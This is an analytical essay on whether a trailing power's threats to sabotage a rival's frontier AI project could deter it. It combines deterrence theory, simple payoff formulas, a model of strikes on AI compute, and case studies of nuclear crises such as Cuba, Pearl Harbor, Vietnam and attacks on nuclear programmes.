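Hendrycks and Khoja are right only if both sides agree that a state may use force to preserve the distribution of power, that this project would overturn it, and that the leader is seeking dominance rather than just better AI. American officials have made the last point easier to believe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote the government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. They define racing to include efforts to slow competitors. A government that says it must win and restricts its rival's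 access to chips will struggle to present its next training run as a purely domestic matter. But winning the race is not the same as dominating the losers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would lead to dominance.

The RAND position instead requires agreement either that a state may become as powerful as it likes by peaceful means, or that no single AI project could make it powerful enough to justify an attack. Mazarr relies on the second claim because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. NIPP describes AI as a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons. If that is correct, a state that treated a rival's training run as an attack would have trouble explaining why the rival's industrial growth was not also an attack.

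Mazarr also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description. They write that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is awkward for their claim of self-defence, because Iran regarded those efforts as aggression.

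They also concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger, and they compare the idea to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a leading power under threat will probably see itself as the victim and resist accordingly.

A narrower demand might be easier to agree on. Rehman and colleagues objected that halting AI development would hurt the leader about as much as sabotage, so the threat would give it little reason to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest aiming threats at especially risky methods, above all AI research with no human involvement. A leader could then comply by avoiding one method while continuing with the rest. If it had not yet used that method, the threat would be deterrence, and the leader could comply without visibly backing down.

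The chance to make such a threat may not last. AI systems are taking over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when the leader crosses the line. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, but Schelling thought some part of the warning was unclear or unconvincing. By the time Kennedy decided to resist, the missiles were already there, so he had to compel the Soviet Union to remove them.

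### Whether the label changes behaviour

The defender's advantage depends on what each government believes it already has, and that belief affects how much risk the government will run. Calling one side the defender does not change who has to move first or the deadline for doing so. A training run uses the same chips and finishes on the same day whatever anyone calls it, and the trailing power still has to act before then.

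In the island example, the fear of further demands raised the holder's resolve to 0.30, while the challenger's was 0.17. If both sides know this, the challenger has no reason to start a crisis. But if each state believes the island is already its own, each has a resolve of 0.30 and thinks the other's is 0.17. Each then enters the crisis expecting the other to quit before the total risk of war exceeds 17 per cent. They discover their mistake only after running that risk. Each may then conclude that its opponent is reckless, when the opponent also believes it is defending its own island.

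The restraint that Powell expects from a challenger facing a more resolute defender may also disappear if neither state thinks it is the challenger.

Suppose the two AI powers likewise both see themselves as defenders. The leader sees stopping as surrendering a right, which raises its resolve from 0.44 to 0.56. The trailing power fears that giving way would invite further demands, which lowers its payoff for giving way from −80 to −90 and raises its resolve from 0.82 to 0.91. The trailing power is still more resolute, but the leader may now hold on until the total risk of disaster reaches 56 per cent. If both sides believe they are defending something, a crisis can therefore become much more dangerous even though the same side would still win.

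If sabotage begins, the distinction between deterrence and compellence may matter less. Schelling observed that it can disappear once fighting starts, because both sides use much the same methods to take, hold or recover what they want. After a few months of hacking and retaliation, each government might be demanding that the other stop first.

*Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, distinguishes unilateral deterrence, in which only one side wants to change the status quo, from mutual deterrence, in which both do. It reports that unilateral deterrence is more stable, and suggests that a state can escape mutual deterrence by deciding that it is satisfied with the status quo. That suggestion helps little when both governments already say they are satisfied but mean different things by "satisfied".

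The two countries could instead agree on a status quo. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both. If they wrote down a limit on training runs, exceeding it would be a breach, and a warning against doing so would be defensive by a standard both had accepted. But they would first have to choose the limit. Freezing both sides at their present level would preserve the American lead, while a limit that let China catch up would look to Washington like the Chinese strategy that NIPP describes.

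Even a successful negotiation might leave each side wanting to change the terms later. According to *Deterrence theory*, research on military disputes has found that settlements imposed by one side are more stable than negotiated ones, which both sides may have to be deterred from breaking.

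## When carrying out a sabotage threat would pay

A trailing power may have more resolve than the leader and sincerely believe it is defending itself, yet have nothing to gain by attacking. A leader that knows this will doubt the threat. The credibility of a sabotage threat therefore depends on what the sabotage would achieve as well as on the stakes.

### Punishment and prevention

Suppose Anna warns Ben that she will report him to the tax office if he builds his wall. If he builds it anyway, reporting him won't restore her access to her garage, and he may report her in return. The threat was useful only while it might change his mind. If she instead threatens to carry off each day's bricks at night, she has a reason to do it even after Ben ignores her, because removing the bricks lets her keep driving to her garage.

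Reporting Ben would be punishment, while carrying off the bricks would be prevention, which deterrence theorists usually call denial. MIRI's examples are economic sanctions for punishment and arming an ally against attack for denial. Nuclear retaliation is almost pure punishment, since firing back does not save cities already destroyed. A state may still punish an opponent to convince future ones that it carries out its threats. But a trailing power that expects permanent subordination has few future disputes in which that reputation would help.

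Sabotage is mainly prevention, because it slows the project that the trailing power fears. The trailing power may therefore want to carry out a sabotage threat even after the leader has ignored it, which is one advantage over a nuclear threat. Only the last step of the MAIM ladder, hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, is mainly punishment.

MIRI, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work, argues that credible threats of denial, or prevention, tend to be more stable than threats of punishment and less likely to escalate. But it argues that they may not deter unless they all but guarantee that the project will fail. A leader that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay. MIRI concludes that the trailing power would then have to threaten punishment as well, which brings back the danger of a wider war.

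In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney similarly contrast sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can be confident that its retaliation would devastate the attacker, but nobody can be that confident about sabotage, because the leader can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. If the trailing power doubts that an attack would work and fears retaliation, the leader may be able to deter it from attacking.

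### What an attack would gain

The trailing power in the worked example valued subordination at −80 and war at −100. Suppose it is sure to become subordinate if it does nothing, and is considering one act of sabotage. The attack leads to war with probability r, here 20 per cent. If there is no war, the sabotage works with probability p, here 50 per cent, and averts a fraction f of the loss from subordination. Whatever happens, the attack also brings a lesser penalty, C, worth 5, such as sanctions. Compared with doing nothing, the trailing power gains

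−20r + (1 − r) × p × f × 80 − C

The 20 is how much worse war is than subordination. The value of f depends on what the trailing power can do with the time it wins. If a successful attack delayed the leader long enough to cut the chance of subordination from 100 to 70 per cent, f would be 0.3. The gain would then be −4 + 9.6 − 5, or +0.6, and the attack would barely be worth making. If f were 0.1, the result would be −4 + 3.2 − 5, or −5.8. The attack breaks even when f is about 0.28.

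The same government would run a risk of up to 82 per cent to make the leader stop, according to the formula for resolve. It should still refuse to attack at a 20 per cent risk when f is 0.1, because the attack fails half the time and averts only a tenth of the loss when it succeeds. Even if subordination were as bad as war, at −100, the attack would leave the trailing power worse off by 1. The attack would be worthwhile only if subordination were worse than −104, so only for a government that would rather have a war than submit.

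Tan derives a comparable threshold for a nuclear first strike. If the strike disarms the enemy with probability π, costs I to launch and brings retaliation worth D when it fails, the prize has to be worth at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the attacker loses 10 by striking and would lose another 200 to retaliation if the strike fails. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 220 to justify the strike. With a one in ten chance, it must be worth at least 1,900, nearly nine times as much.

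The trailing power's result also depends heavily on how bad war would be. If war is valued at −1,000 and f is 0.3, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 0.75 per cent. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would probably carry a higher risk.

The formula also leaves out the leader's anger. If the leader treated its rival more harshly after an attack, raising the harm from subordination from 80 to 90, the gain of 0.6 would become a loss of 6.2.

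In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of states going to war to secure the advantages of AGI, or to deny them to a rival, to be low in absolute terms. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that matter most in RAND's version of the paper: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to terms in the formula. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight its rival eventually loses less by risking war now.

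RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes the trailing power's threat less credible, because the leader would be the one with a monopoly to preserve. One possible reason for the finding is that the leader would be attacking a smaller programme, which could less easily replace what it lost.

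### How long strikes would delay the leader

A quantitative model posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 estimates how far destroying AI chips would set back the United States or China. Its author, whom Delaney mentored, started from the view that nobody knows how practical it is for countries to sabotage each other's AI projects.

The model starts with the "effective compute" a state needs to reach a milestone such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence. Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new method halves the number of chips needed to train an AI, the chips a state already owns count double. The author took the milestones and the rate of algorithmic progress from the AI Futures Project, used a published forecast of the world's chip supply, and estimated each country's share of chips from Epoch AI's data. In the model, China has about 14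 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start and 9 per cent by the time of the strike. The model removes some of the target's compute and calculates how much later the target reaches the milestone.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
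| Minimal, supply chain only | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Almost ten times the peak delay, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and the supply chain | A similar peak, but the strike stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delays |

Destroying the data centres achieves little because, on current trends, each year adds more compute than the year before. Attacking the factories cuts off only future chips, which hardly matters once the target has installed most of what it needs. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the target by at most three years. Across all the scenarios, the author suggests thinking of strikes as a delay of one to five years.

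The target could recover some of this time by pooling its remaining chips. AI companies use part of their compute to serve customers, and several companies compete for the rest. In the model, the government can give the leading company nine tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, to use only for research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might therefore leave the leading American company with more compute, if it frightened the US government into taking control of the chips.

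These results come from a model that covers only attacks on compute. It assumes that AI research will keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the work, so better algorithms soon make up for lost chips. It also assumes that the target will pay whatever it costs to keep to its original schedule. The author expects private investors to be reluctant to fund data centres that a foreign state might destroy, so the delay could be much longer unless the government replaced their money. The three-year limit therefore describes how fast a determined leader could recover, whereas the threat is meant to persuade the leader not to continue.

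A three-year delay could be very valuable to China, whose best public models are about three months behind, but only if Chinese AI kept advancing in the meantime. The LessWrong author judges a pre-emptive Chinese strike "almost infeasible". China would have to hit far more targets than the United States would, at least several dozen, with armed forces much less able to operate far from home. Because Chinese developers depend on imported Nvidia chips, an attack on the American supply chain would also damage their own. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would probably end up further behind than it started, which would make f zero or negative.

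This judgment does not directly contradict Delaney's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it feared disempowerment, because that estimate includes hacking and covert sabotage, which the model leaves out. If both are right, most of that 60 per cent has to come from methods short of missile strikes.

A state with little AI of its own would have less to lose from a counterstrike. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI by other means. The LessWrong author suggests that a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure might threaten both leading countries' projects in order to gain more time to negotiate. But slowing the leader would not help such a state catch up, so the delay would be worth little without an agreement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,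 Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A government that expected other countries to become more worried about those risks would have more reason to seek a delay.

### Why the will to attack comes too late

An attack on the supply chain works best years before superintelligence, while most of the necessary chips do not yet exist. But that is also when there is the least evidence that superintelligence is coming, or that it would make the leader dominant. By the time the danger is obvious, the leader already has most of the chips it needs.

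The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that early on, the trailing power puts the chance of subordination at only 20 per cent, so it expects to lose 16 by doing nothing. A successful attack would avert half that loss. Years later, it is certain of subordination, but an attack would avert only a tenth of the loss. The other figures are the same as before.

| When it decides | Expected loss if it does nothing | f | Gain from attacking |
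|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with the evidence available then | 16 | 0.5 | −18.6 |
| Late | 80 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| Early, if it already knew what it will learn later | 80 | 0.5 | +7.0 |

An early attack would have been the right choice, but the government has no good reason to launch one at the time, because even with no risk of war it would avert an expected loss of only 4, less than the penalty of 5. When the government later believes in the danger, it has more reason to attack, but still not enough to justify an attack.

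Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, arguing that it would take months to produce superintelligence and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. MIRI replies that this is the latest point at which anyone could possibly react. In the LessWrong model, destroying chip factories would achieve little by then, and the attacker would have to strike the leader's data centres directly. Mazarr adds that a leader that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent the attack. The trailing power could then no longer threaten to prevent superintelligence, though it might still be able to threaten punishment if its nuclear weapons survived.

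In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 barring a deliberate slowdown. If that is right, the period in which attacks on chip production would be most effective may already be ending. Those who expect slower progress would put that period later and see less danger in waiting, so a government that shared their forecast would have little reason to attack now.

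MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A rival can observe these more easily, and attacking them early would cause a longer delay. But other countries would have to treat building a large data centre as grounds for attack, years before anyone could show it was dangerous. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Because ordinary businesses use the same chips, the leader would also have to give up more, and would have more reason to resist.

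The trailing power could try to solve the timing problem by attacking repeatedly instead of once. Sustained attacks cause the longest delays in the LessWrong model, but each new round could start a war. If a campaign raised f to 0.6 and the total risk of war to 50 per cent, with everything else the same, the trailing power would lose 3 by carrying it out. It would also find it harder to negotiate an end to the fighting.

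### Covert, cyber and military sabotage

Kinds of sabotage differ in how much they delay the leader, how much they cost, and what response they are likely to provoke.

Covert sabotage is the least risky for the trailing power. The leader may not know who was responsible, or even that anyone was, so it has less reason and less support for retaliating. Suppose a covert operation carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a penalty of 1, still works half the time, and averts just 5 per cent of the loss when it does. The trailing power would gain about 0.8, slightly more than from the first attack in the example, which averted 30 per cent but was far more dangerous.

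The leader can easily believe a threat of this kind but may not care. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen any form of attack halt AI development in an exercise, though the sample was small. Secrecy also weakens the threat as a means of persuasion, since a leader that blames its delays on an accident has no reason to give in.

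Covert sabotage might do more by creating doubt than by slowing research. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States reluctant to trust American models with sensitive military work by tampering with them, or merely claiming to have done so. That would reduce the American military advantage even if American research continued at full speed.

Open cyberattacks are riskier for the saboteur, because the leader is more likely to identify it and reply with sanctions or attacks of its own. The LessWrong author also expects later attacks to achieve less, as the target strengthens its defences after each serious incident. Delaney points out that governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. But the trailing power can count less on a mild reply as its attacks do more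 damage, and governments may not tolerate one that cripples an AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Military strikes do the most visible damage, but they are the most likely to start a war and the hardest to present as limited. A strike on a handful of sites, accompanied by an offer to negotiate, might pass as a single warning, but the LessWrong model implies that delaying the leader by several years would require hitting dozens of targets. Strikes would also encourage the leader to move its AI work into protected military facilities, where the attacker would know less about it and the developers might put weapons ahead of safety.

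The leader's defences affect which of these options remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at AI projects to improve until covert sabotage and cyberattacks may no longer work. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. For those who want sabotage threats to restrain the leader, Delaney suggests that AI companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a frightened rival can see more of their work and has an alternative to missiles. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

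## What past crises show about stakes and power

The brinkmanship model predicts that the side with more at stake will usually win a crisis, because it will take more risk. A simpler view is that the stronger side wins. If the brinkmanship model is right, threatening sabotage makes more sense for a trailing power. Political scientists have tested both views against the crises of the past century, and their results conflict.

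### Crises between nuclear powers

Kroenig studied 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. These crises involved 26 pairings of opponents, and he counted each pairing once from either side, which gave him 52 observations. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, appears once as a win for the United States, which had the larger arsenal, and once as a loss for the Soviet Union, which had the smaller one. He treated a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as successful only if it achieved its basic goals, so a stalemate counts as a failure for both.

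States with nuclear superiority succeeded in crises 53 per cent of the time and inferior states 15 per cent, according to Kroenig's reply to critics, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013). The advantage remained after Kroenig accounted for conventional military strength.

Stakes are harder to measure than warheads. Kroenig used a state's distance from a crisis as a proxy for its stakes, assuming that a crisis close to home matters more, and found only "some support" for the idea that stakes affect outcomes. The weak result may partly reflect a poor measure. Judged by distance, a dispute over a data centre in Texas would matter far more to the United States than to China, even if China's leaders expected the data centre to end their rule.

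The result for superiority is less secure than it looks. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed the same data in *Survivability not Superiority*. The two observations for each pairing are not independent, because one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. Kroenig's method allowed for this, but a data error sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26, which overstated the certainty of the result. In the original analysis, if superiority made no difference, chance would produce an association this strong about 3 times in 1,000. After Higgins and colleagues corrected the error and used a method better suited to small samples, the figure was about 7 in 100, above the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

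Higgins and colleagues also disputed who had won some of the crises. Kroenig recorded the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, relying on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. He recorded the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory, but China may never have intended to invade. If it only wanted to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence, it succeeded too. Higgins and colleagues proposed seven corrections. Even if each had only a 5 per cent chance of being right, the effect of nuclear superiority was no longer statistically significant at a looser threshold of 10 per cent.

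In all but two of the observations, the state with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces, so the data can hardly show which kind of strength helped. Higgins and colleagues linked success most consistently to a secure second-strike capability, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If they are right, a trailing power that protects its arsenal loses little by having a smaller one.

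Nuclear superiority may also matter only when the gap is modest. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* that the association between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between arsenals widens. They argue that a state with a vastly smaller arsenal would face annihilation in a war, so it gives way before a crisis starts unless backing down also threatens its existence. The weak states that enter crises are therefore unusually determined. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, so by this argument, if China openly entered a nuclear crisis over AI, it would probably see subordination as a threat to its existence.

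### Demands backed by force

A demand that the leader stop an AI project already under way is a compellent threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 by states with and without nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. For example, they did not count the 1991 Gulf War as a success because the United States had to fight after Iraq ignored its ultimatum.

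| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

Only ten of the successful threats came from nuclear powers. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other differences between the cases, they could no longer distinguish the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. They explain the poor record of nuclear powers partly by stakes. A state defending itself may be fighting for survival, but a challenger rarely is, so few people believe it would use nuclear weapons to get its way. A trailing power that sincerely feared permanent subordination would be an exception.

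However, their data do not show that higher stakes help a state win disputes. In a critique of their earlier article on the same data, Kroenig pointed out that stakes did not predict success at a statistically significant level there either. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the data, but it may have more to do with how Sechser and Fuhrmann measured stakes. They treated disputes over territory or leadership as high-stakes and disputes over policy as low-stakes. This classifies the issue without recording which side cared more about it. It would also put most AI disputes in the low-stakes group, whatever the trailing power feared.

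Some cases count against both stakes and strength as explanations of who prevails. American threats failed to make North Korea release the crew of the *Pueblo*, a captured spy ship, in 1968, or to make Iran release the US embassy hostages in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann judge that these disputes mattered considerably more to Washington than to its opponents, which could have given way without much harm to their security. But yielding to an American threat may itself have been a heavy political loss for them.

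The two studies may not contradict each other. CNAS (2014) suggested that nuclear weapons could be poor tools of coercion in general, while a larger arsenal still helps in crises between nuclear powers, where the danger of nuclear war is greater.

Richard Betts compared Cold War crises in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) and found that neither the balance of interests nor the balance of power was enough to explain them. Stakes alone don't easily explain why the United States hinted at nuclear war in the 1950s over Quemoy and Matsu, small islands just off the Chinese coast that arguably mattered more to China. Nuclear superiority alone also doesn't easily explain why American leaders feared Soviet retaliation in the Berlin and Cuban crises, when they had by far the larger arsenal.

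### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

The findings may conflict partly because they combine crises that work in different ways. Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, sort crises by whether either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation.

| Type of crisis | Reason to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
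|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Good | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Good | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces if it escalates far enough | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Poor | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Poor | Nuclear forces | A future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

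Resolve is the main influence in only one of the four types of crisis, brinkmanship. Because stability-instability crises are the safest, governments enter them over less important issues, and Bell and Macdonald expect them to be common in statistical data. A study that groups them with the Cuban missile crisis could therefore find that stakes have little effect, even if stakes decided every brinkmanship crisis.

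A dispute over AI could be any of the four. If the sabotage were limited to hacking and both governments were confident it would not escalate, the outcome would depend mainly on who was better at hacking and at repairing the damage. The dispute would be closer to brinkmanship if cyberattacks might disrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons, or if neither side knew which attacks the other would treat as acts of war.

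If the trailing power thought AI was about to make its nuclear arsenal useless, it might have a reason to use it while it still could. That fear raises its stakes more than any other, but it also moves the crisis towards the firestorm type, in which the nuclear balance matters more and the leader probably has the advantage.

### Hidden stakes and missing crises

Analysts often judge how much a crisis mattered to each side when they already know who won, which makes their reasoning circular. Kertzer avoided this problem by measuring resolve separately. Measures based on distance or territory also avoid it, but they miss much of what leaders cared about.

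A harder problem is that states choose which crises to enter. Suppose 100 disputes arise. In 60 of them, one side obviously has more at stake and the other gives way before there is a crisis. The other 40, in which the stakes look about even, become crises, and the side with slightly more at stake wins 20 of them. A historian who studies only those 40 crises will conclude that stakes make no difference, even though stakes decided the other 60 disputes.

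Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides of the debate about nuclear superiority have neglected this problem. A government that stays in a crisis as it escalates has already taken its own and its opponent's visible strengths and interests into account, so these can no longer predict who will win. The outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A large nuclear advantage is more likely to make the target concede when the threat is a surprise, because the target did not allow for it when it entered the dispute.

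Downes and Glaser counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, explicitly or implicitly, to use nuclear weapons. They found just ten since 1945 and judged that three succeeded: the American threat to keep dropping atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. The revised version of their paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps the distinction between the two routes. Hendrycks and colleagues publicly described sabotage threats in March 2025, so a leader that has continued developing AI since then has had the chance to take them into account. An AI crisis would therefore probably not be a surprise, and comparing the stakes in advance might be a poor way to predict who would back down.

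Some concessions may be missing from the record because a state gave way before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened much with nuclear threats, because a concession large enough to matter would be easy to notice. An AI company's decision not to start a training run would be much harder to notice.

Success rates also depend on how much a state demands. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. Both succeed half the time, but the strong states gain 45 per cent on average and the weak ones 15. A trailing power might succeed if it demanded an end to one dangerous method of AI research but fail if it demanded a complete halt.

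There are too few cases, and too many ways to interpret them, to settle statistically whether stakes or strength matter more. Individual cases can still show how governments behaved when they faced choices like those of a trailing or leading AI power.

### Japan's attack on a stronger state

In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had been getting about four fifths of its oil from America, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. The American navy was also building ships faster than Japan could. Japan's leaders could abandon much of their empire in China or fight before they became too weak. On 7 December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began to seize South-East Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

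Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was several times the size of theirs. They hoped that early victories would persuade Americans to accept a settlement instead of fighting a long war on the other side of the Pacific. In effect, they were relying on stronger resolve to make up for having less power.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the dispute was about China and Indochina, where Japan probably had more at stake than the United States. Japan counted on the United States having little at stake, but the attack killed about 2,400 Americans and so raised the stakes for the United States. Congress declared war the next day with one vote against, and the United States fought until Japan surrendered.

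Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor shows that a weaker state may attack a stronger one when it sees its position getting steadily worse. Like the oil embargo on Japan, American chip restrictions deprive a rival of something it needs and cannot easily replace. A missile strike on American data centres could also raise American resolve, as Pearl Harbor did, though it might kill far fewer people.

The differences mostly make a Chinese attack less likely. Japan attacked the fleet so it could take the oil it lacked, while bombing a data centre in Texas would not give China chips. China can also make some chips itself and catch up partly through theft. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941, so Japan's leaders were not risking the destruction of their country within hours.

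### Nuclear programmes that rivals left alone

The Soviet Union after 1945 is a closer match. It trailed the United States in a new technology that might decide wars, and for four years it had no atomic bomb. It put enormous resources into catching up and did not attack the American programme. In August 1949 it tested a bomb closely based on an American design that its spies had stolen.

Soviet restraint during the American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that the Soviet government was unwilling to strike, because it had little ability to do so. Its bombers could not have reached the bomb factories in Tennessee and Washington State and returned. The Soviet government also had less reason to be desperate than a power facing superintelligence might have. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, the Red Army could threaten Western Europe in response, and Soviet scientists could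 expect to end the monopoly.

Covert sabotage would have been easier than an air raid. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and passed its secrets to Moscow. Neither Fuchs nor the other known Soviet spies there seem to have sabotaged the work. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies for most of that time, and sabotage might have exposed the spies and stopped the flow of secrets. China would face a similar choice between sabotage and spying for as long as it could steal American AI research.

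William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how the United States, then the stronger state, debated whether to stop China from developing a bomb in the early 1960s. In July 1963, President Kennedy had a diplomat sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only delay them. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

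The United States, the leader in this case, could have attacked a much weaker China. It held back partly because it expected an attack only to delay China's nuclear program, and sabotage of AI has the same problem. But it also thought it could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas a trailing power that expected permanent subordination would have much more to lose by waiting. Johnson's advisers were still willing to look closely at striking the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for another reason.

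Five years later, during the border conflict of 1969, the Soviet Union threatened the same programme. Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, and Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike. Downes and Glaser judge that the practice attacks failed to sway China but that the inquiries helped bring it back to border talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the threat worked, but consider the Soviet victory "feeble". The Soviet Union had asked China only to negotiate, and China kept its nuclear weapons. An AI leader that agreed to talks under threat, but kept training its models during them, would concede about as much as China did.

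### The weaker side in Vietnam

Vietnam is the best-known example of a weaker side winning because it cared more. In 1964, the United States threatened North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, and North Vietnam refused. American forces won most of the large battles that followed. They withdrew in 1973, after about 58,000 Americans and many times more North Vietnamese had died, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

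Andrew Mack explained such defeats in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). For the weaker side, the war is about survival, so it can demand almost unlimited sacrifices. The stronger side is not in danger of invasion, and as the war drags on, its citizens and politicians increasingly ask why they are fighting. The weaker side only has to avoid defeat until the stronger side loses the will to continue.

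The United States had a large nuclear arsenal and North Vietnam had none, yet Washington could not convincingly threaten to use it. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle. Downes and Glaser explain why this failed. Nixon wanted Soviet leaders, but not the American public, to notice the alert, so the measures were too limited to be frightening. Nobody clearly told Moscow what the alert was for, so Soviet leaders had to guess what to do. A trailing power that secretly sabotaged a data centre and hoped the leading power would understand the message could fail for the same reason.

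If Mack is right, a trailing power could outlast a stronger leader if it believed it was fighting for its survival and the leader was fighting only for an advantage. But North Vietnam won by prolonging the war, and a trailing AI power may not be able to do that, because its position gets worse each month that the leader's project continues. North Vietnam was also fighting on what it considered its own soil, and the Americans could leave without endangering the United States. If a trailing power launched missiles at American data centres, the Americans would be the ones defending their own soil, and voters would easily understand why they were fighting.

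### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. The first two conditions plausibly apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and disagree on much of foreign policy. The third would give an American government more reason to attack a Chinese project than a Chinese government would have to attack an American one.

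In the best-known peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes, the attackers had stronger forces than their targets. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. No weaker state has openly attacked a great power's nuclear programme in peacetime.

That record may understate the willingness of weaker states, because they have had few chances. Most of the countries that tried to build a bomb after 1949 were weaker than the states that most feared them. Weak states are also less able to reach distant, well-defended sites. Cyberattacks may make those sites easier to reach, and none of the weaker states in these cases had a force comparable to China's.

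A strike may not delay a program even when it hits its target. After losing the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, and outsiders discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The leader's AI projects would be harder to destroy than a single reactor at a known site.

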